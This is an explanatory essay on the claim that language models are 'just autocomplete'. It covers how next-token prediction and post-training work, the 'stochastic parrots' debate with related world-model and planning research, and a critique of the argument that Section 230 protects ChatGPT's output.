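# The claim that language models are "just autocomplete": its part in early AI policy and how it held up

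## How a language model writes text, and what "just autocomplete" claims

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around such models. Phone keyboards and email programs also suggest the next word, and between 2020 and 2024 scholars, lobbyists, judges and officials often described language models as "just autocomplete". Many of them used this description to support a conclusion about what the models can do or how the law should treat them, for instance that they cannot reason, or that their output should be treated like the suggestions in a search box. The autocomplete framing means describing a language model as nothing more than a next-token predictor to support such a conclusion.

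### One token at a time

A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit a language model reads and writes. Next-token prediction means giving every possible next token a probability, given the text so far. Take the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A model might return the following probabilities (the figures are illustrative):

| Candidate token | Probability |
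|---|---|
| Mary | 0.70 |
| the | 0.12 |
| her | 0.05 |
| John | 0.01 |
| all other tokens together | 0.12 |

A separate rule then picks one token. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, showed that always taking the most likely token soon gives flat and repetitive text. Developers therefore usually let the program pick at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. Suppose it picks "Mary". The program adds "Mary" to the sentence and runs the model again on the longer text, where a full stop might now have a probability of 0.55 and "and" 0.20. This cycle, called the generation loop, repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end.

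Each turn of the loop needs one forward pass, a single run of the network that turns the input text into probabilities for the next token in a fixed number of steps. Lee and Trott explain in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* that the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, turns each word into a list of 12,288 numbers. Its 96 layers then revise those lists in turn until the last list holds the information needed for the prediction. They also report that researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, traced how the smaller GPT-2 processes the Mary and John sentence. Two components marked the second "John" as a repeat, four others blocked that name from being copied forward, and three more copied "Mary" into the final position, all of which relied on context that a table of which words tend to follow "to" would not contain.

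No step repeats within a forward pass. Wolfram contrasts this with an ordinary computer, which sends its results through the same parts many times. A forward pass lacks the ordinary computer's control flow, which is the ability to repeat steps, branch on conditions and determine when to stop. The generation loop around the forward pass brings back one kind of repetition, because the model takes its own earlier tokens as input.

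The idea of next-token prediction goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had people guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. One subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Another, who kept guessing until each letter was correct, needed only one guess for 79 of 102. Shannon also described an ideal predictor that ranks every letter by its probability given the letters before it, and a language model computes the same quantity for tokens. Simply counting word sequences in existing text cannot produce these probabilities. Wolfram calculates that 40,000 common words form 1.6 billion possible pairs and about 60 trillion triples, far more than all existing text could cover. A neural network can estimate probabilities even for sequences that nobody has written. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token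 Prediction* (2025) traces the method from Shannon to present models. GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 made it famous, and GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers called weights.

### From text predictor to assistant

In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers show the network an enormous body of text and score each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A network that gave "Mary" a probability of 0.70 receives a penalty of 0.36, and one that gave it 0.01 receives 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average penalty. This stage produces a base model, which behaves quite unlike a chatbot.

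Kelsey Piper compared a base model with a current assistant in a 2026 essay for the magazine The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She installed the GPT-2 base model on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and an election to Congress in 1887. These claims are false, and many people call such fabrications hallucinations. When Piper added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated the request as more text to continue and produced a story about a Mrs Taylor and a letter. A current assistant answered in verse and correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes. Part of the gap comes from GPT-2's small size rather than its lack of training in conversation.

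Size alone does not explain how a model responds. When OpenAI asked the far larger GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the model returned a list of similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. The list was a plausible continuation, because a web page with one such request may well be a worksheet with several. In *An AI to follow instructions* (Axios, 2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt came from "a random webpage". The retrained version, InstructGPT, replied that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

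Post-training is training after the first stage of text prediction, using examples of good answers, human ratings or rewards for correct results. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the steps. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on example answers written by people. People then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict the rankings. That network's scores served as the reward for further training of GPT-3. Raters preferred the retrained model's outputs to the original's, even when the retrained model had 1.3 billion weights and the original had 175 billion.

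In 2022 this was a small addition. It used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining, and OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, which supports those who think only the base model matters. Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, dates the era of ever-larger pretraining to 2018–2023 and describes a later shift to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" for the model of that name. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) put reinforcement learning at 17 per cent of total compute for one complete development effort. The share evidently varies a good deal between developers, but in both cases it is well above the 2022 level.

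Much of the newer training targets the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer and can read back. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained with rewards to write long chains of thought before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. A model without this training answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning model listed pencil, coffee beans and candle as candidates, compared them with the clues and chose coffee.

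Tool use means the model calls outside programs such as a search engine, a calculator or a code runner. The model still only writes tokens. Software around it recognises some of them as a command, runs it and adds the result to the text, which becomes input for the next forward pass. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, taking many steps towards a task and receiving the result of each. In a sample session that xAI published, a user asks Grok 4 to find a half-remembered popular post about a word puzzle and legs. Grok 4 searches, identifies the newspaper puzzle from the results, and writes narrower searches until it finds a likely post.

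### Four claims in one phrase

"Just autocomplete" can mean any of four things, and people who use the phrase often pass from one to another without notice.

1. The training claim: developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. The computation claim: the model computes without loops or branches, in a fixed number of steps for each token.
3. The capability claim: the model therefore cannot do certain things, such as reason through a new problem, carry out a plan or cause serious harm.
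4. The status claim: the model, or what it writes, therefore counts in law or morals as something less than an author, a statement or a danger worth regulating.

The status claim differs between legal systems. In the United States, it concerned Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. In the European Union, it concerned whether to impose duties at the level of general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and go into many products.

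The training claim is true of pretraining. The computation claim is true of a single forward pass, but it takes mathematics and experiments to determine how far it limits a model that can write down its intermediate steps. Neither claim establishes what the model can do. We can know how developers scored the network in training without knowing what it had to learn to score well. To predict "Mary", for example, GPT-2 needed some way to work out which of two people had not yet been named as the giver.

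Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, yet the first is good on pitchers of the 1970s and hopeless on whisking an egg. Next-token prediction cannot explain why the two models differ, because both do it. They also make an argument about purpose. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy when its makers added colours and moulds after children started playing with it. WD-40 remains a water displacer, even though many people oil hinges with it, because nobody reformulated it for hinges. Language models are like Play-Doh, since developers have reworked them in post-training to answer questions. This is a good argument against the word "just", but it does not show that a model answers the questions well.

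Claims about a language model's ability should rest on how the whole system performs. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites a test of questions about recent facts in which GPT-4 was 32.6 to 49.0 per cent more accurate with search results in its prompt than without them. The weights were the same in both conditions, so inferring accuracy from the training objective would have given the same answer for both.

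Skill at predicting the next token doesn't guarantee skill at other tasks, either. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that language models now beat people at Shannon's game of guessing the next token but may still plan badly. The paper also distinguishes two activities that are both called next-token prediction. In training, the network always predicts from the true preceding text, while in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes.

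Piper's essay objects to the "just autocomplete" framing as a way of explaining models to the public. She borrows the phrase "highbrow misinformation" from the philosopher Joseph Heath, who coined it for climate claims that are rarely false as worded but mislead nearly everyone who reads them. She criticizes a 2025 Atlantic article in which Tyler Austin Harper wrote that models produce text by making statistical guesses about the next word. One reader of The Argument replied that Harper was correct, writing that "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors" and that fine-tuning merely shifts the predictions.

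The reader is right about the mechanism, since every model in the dispute outputs probabilities for the next token. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities reflect which continuations earned reward rather than what would come next on a web page, so "prediction" describes only the format of the output. Piper's point that an assistant can write deliberately improbable text on request is weaker, because surprising words are the probable continuation of a request for them. She also credits post-training with almost all of the intelligent behaviour, which is more than OpenAI's account of InstructGPT supports. Her better evidence is what the systems did for her while she wrote. Given a request in plain English, Anthropic's Claude had GPT-2 running on her laptop within five minutes. In another window, it found a screenshot of a crashed video game, read the error message and repaired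 the code.

The status claim is the least connected to the engineering. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that if everyone believed these systems only predict tokens, it would be hard to see how anyone could blame them for biased output or think them a threat to humanity. That seems right as a description of how people reason, but it has a gap as an argument, because a conclusion about liability or regulation needs a premise about who supplied the words or who should answer for the harm, and no fact about training provides one. A capable model doesn't automatically acquire rights or duties either. The same philosophers distinguish the token-prediction framing from the "stochastic parrot" metaphor, which concerns whether a model has any grasp of meaning.

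### Three grades of influence

A decision can agree with the autocomplete framing without having been influenced by it. The evidence of influence is strongest when an official text, such as a judgment, statute or regulator's guidance, describes the model as a predictor and bases a conclusion or rule on that description. The evidence is weaker when someone argued for the framing in a brief, hearing or lobbying paper, because the decision-makers may have reached the same result for other reasons. It is weakest when the decision is only consistent with the framing and no document shows that anyone relied on it.

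Academic publishers' rules show how close reading can change a case's grade. Lin examined these rules as they stood in April 2026. The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both state that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". That is a capability claim in the text of the rule itself, though a publisher's rule binds only its authors. The association also warns that models can produce content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible. Lin sees the autocomplete idea there too, but on its wording alone the warning is a resemblance. It describes an error that models do make, and an editor could have written it after reading a few bad manuscripts, without thinking about next-token prediction.

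## The "stochastic parrots" paper and what its authors said models could not do

The phrase "stochastic parrot" dates from a 2021 paper, but the reasoning behind it is older. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, that reasoning began with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018 about whether a system could learn the meaning of language from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller argued that a system could not. The paper won an award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society.

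### Form, meaning and an octopus

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to bring about by using the expression. Someone who says "open the window" wants the listener to do something to a real window. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. They argue that a language model's training text contains expressions but not intents, so a system that learns only from form has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

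They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well because it has seen plenty to imitate. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B's turned out. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can only send the sort of praise B used to send. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and A dies because the octopus can't offer any useful advice.

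Bender and Koller make the same point with two more cases. They say that a system trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never shown a program running, could not work out what a new program would output. They also say that a system trained on English text and a separate pile of unlabelled photographs could not answer a question about what one of the photographs shows. In the appendices they tested GPT-2, which gave useless continuations to a plea for help against a bear and could not complete "Three plus five equals". They took the arithmetic to be beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text.

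Bender and Koller concede more than their paper's reputation suggests. They accept that language models learn "some reflection of meaning" in linguistic form and that this is very useful in applications. They also discuss an objection about unit tests, short pieces of code that state which output a function should give for a certain input. Public Java code is full of these tests, and a learner could in principle get at the meaning of Java from them. They reply that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise such tests, and that the tests would then count as partial grounding, a link to something beyond form. Their argument is most open to attack here, because ordinary text is also full of passages that work like unit tests, such as sums with their answers, recipes with their results, and directions with their destinations. A network that improves its predictions by exploiting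 these passages doesn't need anyone to label them.

### How the 2020 predictions fared

The arithmetic prediction was already wrong when the conference took place. Two months earlier, in May 2020, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense. When the prompt included worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so copying could explain few of the correct answers.

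Later work shows how a model can add numbers without copying. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, as it completed "36+59=". One set of components estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and together they produced 95. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that contained no written sum, such as when the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one, imitating other people's explanations instead of describing the steps it had used.

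The Java prediction has also held up poorly, at least for short expressions. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the line "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and Lindsey and colleagues found components that represented the intermediate 9. This is a single line rather than a program. Such a line is also a unit test, so Bender and Koller could reply that code containing assertions was never form alone. But the claim would then not apply to any model trained on ordinary public code.

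Models that answer questions about pictures learn from images together with related text, which is the connection Bender and Koller said was missing. Their prediction still holds, but it doesn't limit current systems.

The bear and catapult examples are harder to judge. Assistants now help with problems that nobody has described in those words before, as Claude did when it repaired Kelsey Piper's crashed video game. But post-training has also given them signals from outside the text, so they aren't strictly comparable to the octopus. The octopus also has very little to learn from, since it hears only two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes engineering manuals and survival guides.

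Bender and Koller treated failure at these tasks as a sign that a model had not learned meaning. Once a text-only model can do one of them, either text alone was enough to learn some meaning or the task never tested for it. Defenders of the argument can keep its conclusion by saying the task never tested for meaning, but then they can no longer use that conclusion to predict what a model will fail to do.

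### A paper mostly about other things

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who is listed as an author under the pen name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Apart from the title and a section heading, the phrase "stochastic parrot" appears in two sentences of the paper.

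The paper starts with the emissions and expense of training language models. It cites an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Another estimate is that a very small gain in English–German translation, 0.1 points on a standard scale, cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

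"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that a large scrape of the web is not a fair sample of humanity. Developers built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 per cent of American Reddit users in a 2016 survey were men. Another dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which also removed text by gay and transgender people who use some of those words about themselves. The paper argues that models will repeat and amplify the prejudice in such data, and that models trained on old text will preserve old attitudes even as social movements change how people speak. It recommends that developers collect only as much data as they can afford to document.

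A third part of the paper warns researchers against chasing scores on language tests. It contains the paper's bluntest claim about ability, that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do well on these tests. As evidence, it cites two studies in which researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions. The studies show that certain models in 2019 and 2020 exploited shortcuts, but they cannot show that every later success came from shortcuts too.

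Only at this point does the paper introduce the parrot, describing a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability and "without any reference to meaning". It uses the comparison to explain why people misplace their trust in generated text. People automatically look for a speaker's intention behind fluent words, so they will find one even when no one meant anything by them. The paper then lists resulting harms, including automatically written term papers, large numbers of extremist recruitment posts, and fluent but wrong translations. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

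The warning about term papers proved accurate within two years. In a 2023 profile of Bender for New York magazine, Elizabeth Weil mentioned professors who responded to the new chatbots by saying they would stop grading essays. Bender and her colleagues consider such systems dangerous because they write convincingly and understand nothing, while people who use the autocomplete framing to dismiss risks draw the opposite conclusion.

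### Do models only stitch sequences together?

In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text is not based on an intention to communicate, "any model of the world" or any picture of what the reader is thinking. Researchers can test whether a network contains a model of some small world, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did so with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*.

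Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of moves such as "C5" or "D6", and the network learned only to predict the next legal move. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent.

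Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network with a probe, a much smaller program that learns to read some fact from a network's internal numbers. Their best probe misread the state of a square (black, white or empty) 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information, so they altered the internal numbers halfway through a calculation until the probe's reading of one square changed. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, fell from an average of 2.68 per position without the change to 0.12 with it. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors, so the network cannot have been continuing a sequence from its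 training data at those positions.

Othello has simple rules and 60 possible moves, and Li and colleagues left open whether their finding applies to natural language. Follow-up studies have both strengthened and qualified the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a much simpler probe can read the board if it labels discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models all learned the board layout.

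Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, applied a stricter test. A model with a coherent picture of its world should allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation, and it should distinguish sequences that lead to different situations. Models that passed the usual tests often failed this one. A network trained on New York taxi routes nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by its output contained roads that don't exist, and it handled detours poorly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites similar work that found Othello-GPT's picture of the board to be fragmented. The claim that language models have no world model is therefore false as a general statement, but their world models can be patchy enough to fail when circumstances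 change slightly.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary commercial model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Anthropic said its researchers had expected the model to write word by word, with little forethought until the end of the line. To check, they built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they artificially activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time.

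TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* contrasted this result with the view that models are "merely sophisticated autocomplete machines". The result counts against the idea that a next-token predictor considers only the next token, since having a planned word for the end of a line can help the model predict "like" in the middle. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes selected from a larger number. The planning also covers only a single line of verse, which is much simpler than planning a project.

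Four papers in 2026 looked for rhyme planning in models whose weights are public. *What's the Plan?* (2026) reported signs of it across 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changed the rhyme in advance in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion weights, but found that the words in the middle of the line did not adapt to the new ending. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models it tested, but not reliably in smaller ones. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no rhyme plan at the line break in small models across 8,640 generated lines and concluded that they chose the rhyme as they wrote it, though it allows that its tools may have missed a plan in some other form. The evidence for planning ahead is good in larger models, but the studies disagree about small ones, and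 "improvised word by word" may well accurately describe some of them.

### From paper to slogan

The 2021 paper became news before it was published. Gebru tweeted on 2 December 2020 that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. According to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), searches for "large language models" went from zero to 100 in the week after Gebru's tweet, probably on an index where 100 marks the peak. Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes a summary of the paper that MIT Technology Review published on 4 December, three months before the authors presented it at a conference.

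Two years later, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The joke accepts the description but implies that it doesn't rule out understanding, because human speech also comes from learned statistics. Altman offered no evidence that it does, and Bender and Koller's argument would hold even if it did, because it rests on people having intentions about a shared world.

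Researchers in the field were evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed people who had published at least twice in the field's main venues over three years, and 327 replied in May and June 2022. Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed that such a model could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67 per cent for a model that also had images or other data. The question concerned what some model could do in principle and left "understand" undefined, so the answers don't show what respondents thought of GPT-3. About 5 per cent of those eligible replied, and Americans were over-represented. Since 61 per cent of the Americans agreed but only 31 per cent of the Europeans did, a more balanced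 sample might have put agreement below half.

In a 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45 per cent of respondents thought ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten replies. At most about a third, then, could have thought it predicts words. For someone who imagines a database, "it predicts the next word" is a helpful correction because it explains why an answer may be false. The phrase misleads mainly when a speaker goes on to claim that there are things a predictor can never do.

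Bender has kept to her view of meaning. In her slides for a talk, *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023) still used the distinction between form and meaning to explain why models don't "understand", and asked when synthetic text is safe or desirable at all. In an interview article on AI in education, Bender, Costello and colleagues discussed how careless metaphors and humanlike descriptions can hide harms. In May 2026 she returned to the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a set of "frequently unasked questions". In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) recalled watching the phrase on social media for five years, at first out of a linguist's interest in a coinage she could follow from its beginning. She also credited Google with turning the paper into an enormous news story by firing her co-authors.

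In a 2026 blog post, Mitchell wrote that "parroting" refers to how models learn, by predicting each next piece of a text, and that it never meant verbatim playback. She also distinguished language models from the larger AI systems built around them, which she does not regard as stochastic parrots. This considerably narrows what the phrase covers, since nearly everyone who uses a chatbot today is using such a system. Some readers have objected to the phrase for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, either because they consider it an insult whatever Bender intended or because they think the label hardly matters if the systems are useful.

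### What no benchmark can settle

Experiments can test some of what people mean by "stochastic parrot", such as whether a model only repeats word sequences or keeps track of the pieces on a game board. Other parts depend on definitions. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, and only a being with a life outside text can have one, then a model's words have no meaning even if it gets a perfect score on every test. Someone who thinks meaning is just the correct use of words in every situation would take the same score as proof of meaning. More data would not settle this disagreement, nor would it settle whether a word can refer to coconuts for a system that has never encountered one, or whether understanding requires conscious experience.

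In the survey, 51 per cent of researchers thought a text-only model could understand language, but only 36 per cent thought text-only tests could in principle measure how much a model understands. This suggests that many researchers see these as separate questions.

In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggest a way to tell real communicative intent from software that merely steers its output, which is to ask whether the system, "or the organization deploying the system", is accountable for the truth of what it produces. By that standard, two companies could deploy the same network with the same weights, and it would pass only for the one that answers for its statements. The question of accountability matters most to law, because legislators and courts decide who must answer for a chatbot's words. Bender and her colleagues argued for such accountability in a March 2023 policy statement, as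 did Bender in remarks to members of Congress.

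## Section 230: the argument that ChatGPT is legally like autocomplete

In American law, whether a company is liable for what its chatbot writes depends partly on who counts as the author. Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but not the network. In March 2023 Jess Miers, a lawyer at a technology trade association, argued that ChatGPT deserves the same protection because it works much like a search engine or autocomplete. She reasoned in explicit steps from ChatGPT's design to a conclusion about legal responsibility, so each step can be checked. By January 2026 she had rejected one of the argument's main premises.

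### Who counts as the author

Miers published her case as Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She began with a widely used test from the case *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, under which a defendant is immune if it meets three conditions:

1. It provides an "interactive computer service", a category broad enough to include Facebook, Google and Amazon.
2. The lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of the disputed content.
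3. It did not create that content.

The main obstacle for chatbots is the third condition, which denies protection to a service that is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. Nearly every website does something to what its users post, so several courts apply a "material contribution" rule, under which a service loses protection only if it helped make the content unlawful.

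The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, illustrates the rule with a case about Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site. An appeals court held that the site was immune for an open text box where users described the roommate they wanted, even if some descriptions led to discrimination. It was not immune for search and email systems it had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

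Courts have generally sided with search engines under this rule. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that a Google result for his name wrongly linked him to a case about indecency with a child. Google's software had made small changes to other people's text, such as removing spaces and altering the font, and the appeals court held that these changes did not materially contribute to the alleged libel. In *Obado v. Magedson*, a trial court protected both search results and autocomplete, reasoning that an automatic suggestion shows only that "other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name" with the suggested words. Another trial court had said the same about a search engine that suggested the drug Levitra alongside a woman's name.

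Using other people's information doesn't always bring immunity, though. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, Accusearch sold telephone records it had obtained from outside researchers. The court denied it immunity because it had paid the researchers to acquire confidential records, which made its business unlawful.

### Miers's argument

Miers wanted to show that ChatGPT belongs with the snippets and the suggestions. Her argument has six premises:

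1. ChatGPT continues a text in a reasonable way, based on the text in its training.
2. The network that produces each token has no loops and cannot carry out computation with nontrivial control flow. Miers quotes Stephen Wolfram for this.
3. The technology is therefore too unsophisticated to operate without human guidance, which makes it "functionally akin" to ordinary search engines and to autocomplete.
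4. Courts protect search snippets and autocomplete suggestions because their content comes from third parties.
5. ChatGPT's output also comes from third parties, since users supply the prompts and websites supplied the training text.
6. OpenAI does not encourage unlawful prompts, and has added guardrails against them, so it does not materially contribute to anything unlawful in the output.

She concluded that Section 230 protects ChatGPT. She also argued that it should, because small developers could not afford to defend a lawsuit over every prompt a malicious user might think up, and companies facing such suits might stop building guardrails.

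Miers expected companies like OpenAI to face "an uphill battle" in court with this argument, and she thought immunity would probably fail if a company hard-coded unlawful answers into its product. She also warned that a recent appeals ruling, *Henderson v. Public Data*, might leave services that go beyond traditional editorial work open to liability.

### What the quotation left out

The sentence about loops comes from Wolfram's essay on how ChatGPT works. Miers introduces it as a point about ChatGPT's training, but Wolfram is describing what the network can compute when it produces "each token of output". That phrase, which Miers quotes, limits the claim to a single forward pass.

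Further on, Wolfram adds that "there is in a sense still an 'outer loop'", meaning the generation loop. He calls it a "feedback loop" in which every round is visible as a token in the text. Miers left this passage out and applied a statement about one forward pass to the whole product. Researchers have since found that a network gains a lot from such a loop.

Miers also misread Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its result is to carry out each step. He argues that neural networks are bad at such processes, and that essay writing turned out to be easier than people had assumed. Miers wrote that neural networks learn and then "solve" irreducible computations, which is close to the opposite. Wolfram thought a network would need an ordinary computer system as a tool for such work, and OpenAI launched plugins that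 gave ChatGPT outside tools within days of Miers's article.

Wolfram's point that a language model can continue sequences nobody has written before weakens Miers's case more than the missing loop does. Miers wrote that ChatGPT's output is "entirely composed of third-party information scraped from the web", but on Wolfram's account much of that output will be sentences that no third party wrote.

### Whether the engineering mattered

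Wolfram mentions an outer loop that lets ChatGPT repeat steps. Without it, ChatGPT would differ in that respect from a search engine, which is an ordinary computer program full of loops and branches. In *O'Kroley* and *Obado*, the courts looked at where the words or the association had come from and whether Google's software treated all content by the same neutral criteria. The rulings did not depend on how sophisticated the software was.

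Suppose someone looks up Jane Roe, whom a jury once acquitted of fraud. A search engine might display a snippet from a website that wrongly says she was convicted, and autocomplete might suggest "Jane Roe fraud" because many people have typed those words. In both cases, someone outside the company connected Roe with fraud. Miers's comparison is fairly good if a chatbot repeats the website's mistake. But if the user asks only who Roe is, a chatbot might also answer that she went to prison for arson in 2009, when no website had ever connected her with arson. Nobody outside the company supplied that statement, so the reasoning in *Obado* doesn't apply to it.

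Miers could reply that even an invented answer is built from words and patterns that other people wrote. That is true, but it doesn't mean that an accusation in the answer came from those people. Newspaper reporters also learned English from other people, and nobody regards their articles as third-party content for that reason.

Miers already doubted this part of her argument in 2023. In the comments under the article, a reader, P. Orin Zack, asked what would happen if a model took a pattern from one context, applied it to content from another and reached a conclusion that had never appeared on the internet. Miers replied that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" in her opinion. She preferred to argue that the user creates the content by writing the prompt.

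That argument works well when, for example, a user asks for a fake news story calling Jane Roe a thief, because the user has supplied the accusation and the chatbot has only added detail. It works badly when a user simply asks who Roe is, since that user has not accused her of anything. Miers had compared ChatGPT to the open text box on Roommates.com, but that site displayed the words its users typed, whereas a chatbot returns different ones. Zack then asked who the creator would be if a model's output became its next prompt. Miers had already acknowledged that she did not know what would happen once an AI acted without any human prompting. Agents now work through long tasks in roughly the way Zack described, although a person usually gives the first instruction.

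The legal conclusion therefore never depended on loops, since a program can invent a libel or copy one whether or not it has them. Some technical facts do matter, such as whether a model retrieved a passage from a website or made up a claim that was in neither the prompt nor its sources. But these facts concern a particular answer and can't be determined from the network's general design.

### The case against immunity

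Justice Neil Gorsuch had raised the question a few weeks before Miers wrote, when the U.S. Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a February 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos. He cited a definition in the statute that includes "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", which he took to be what search engines typically do. He said that artificial intelligence "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", which would go beyond those activities, "and that is not protected".

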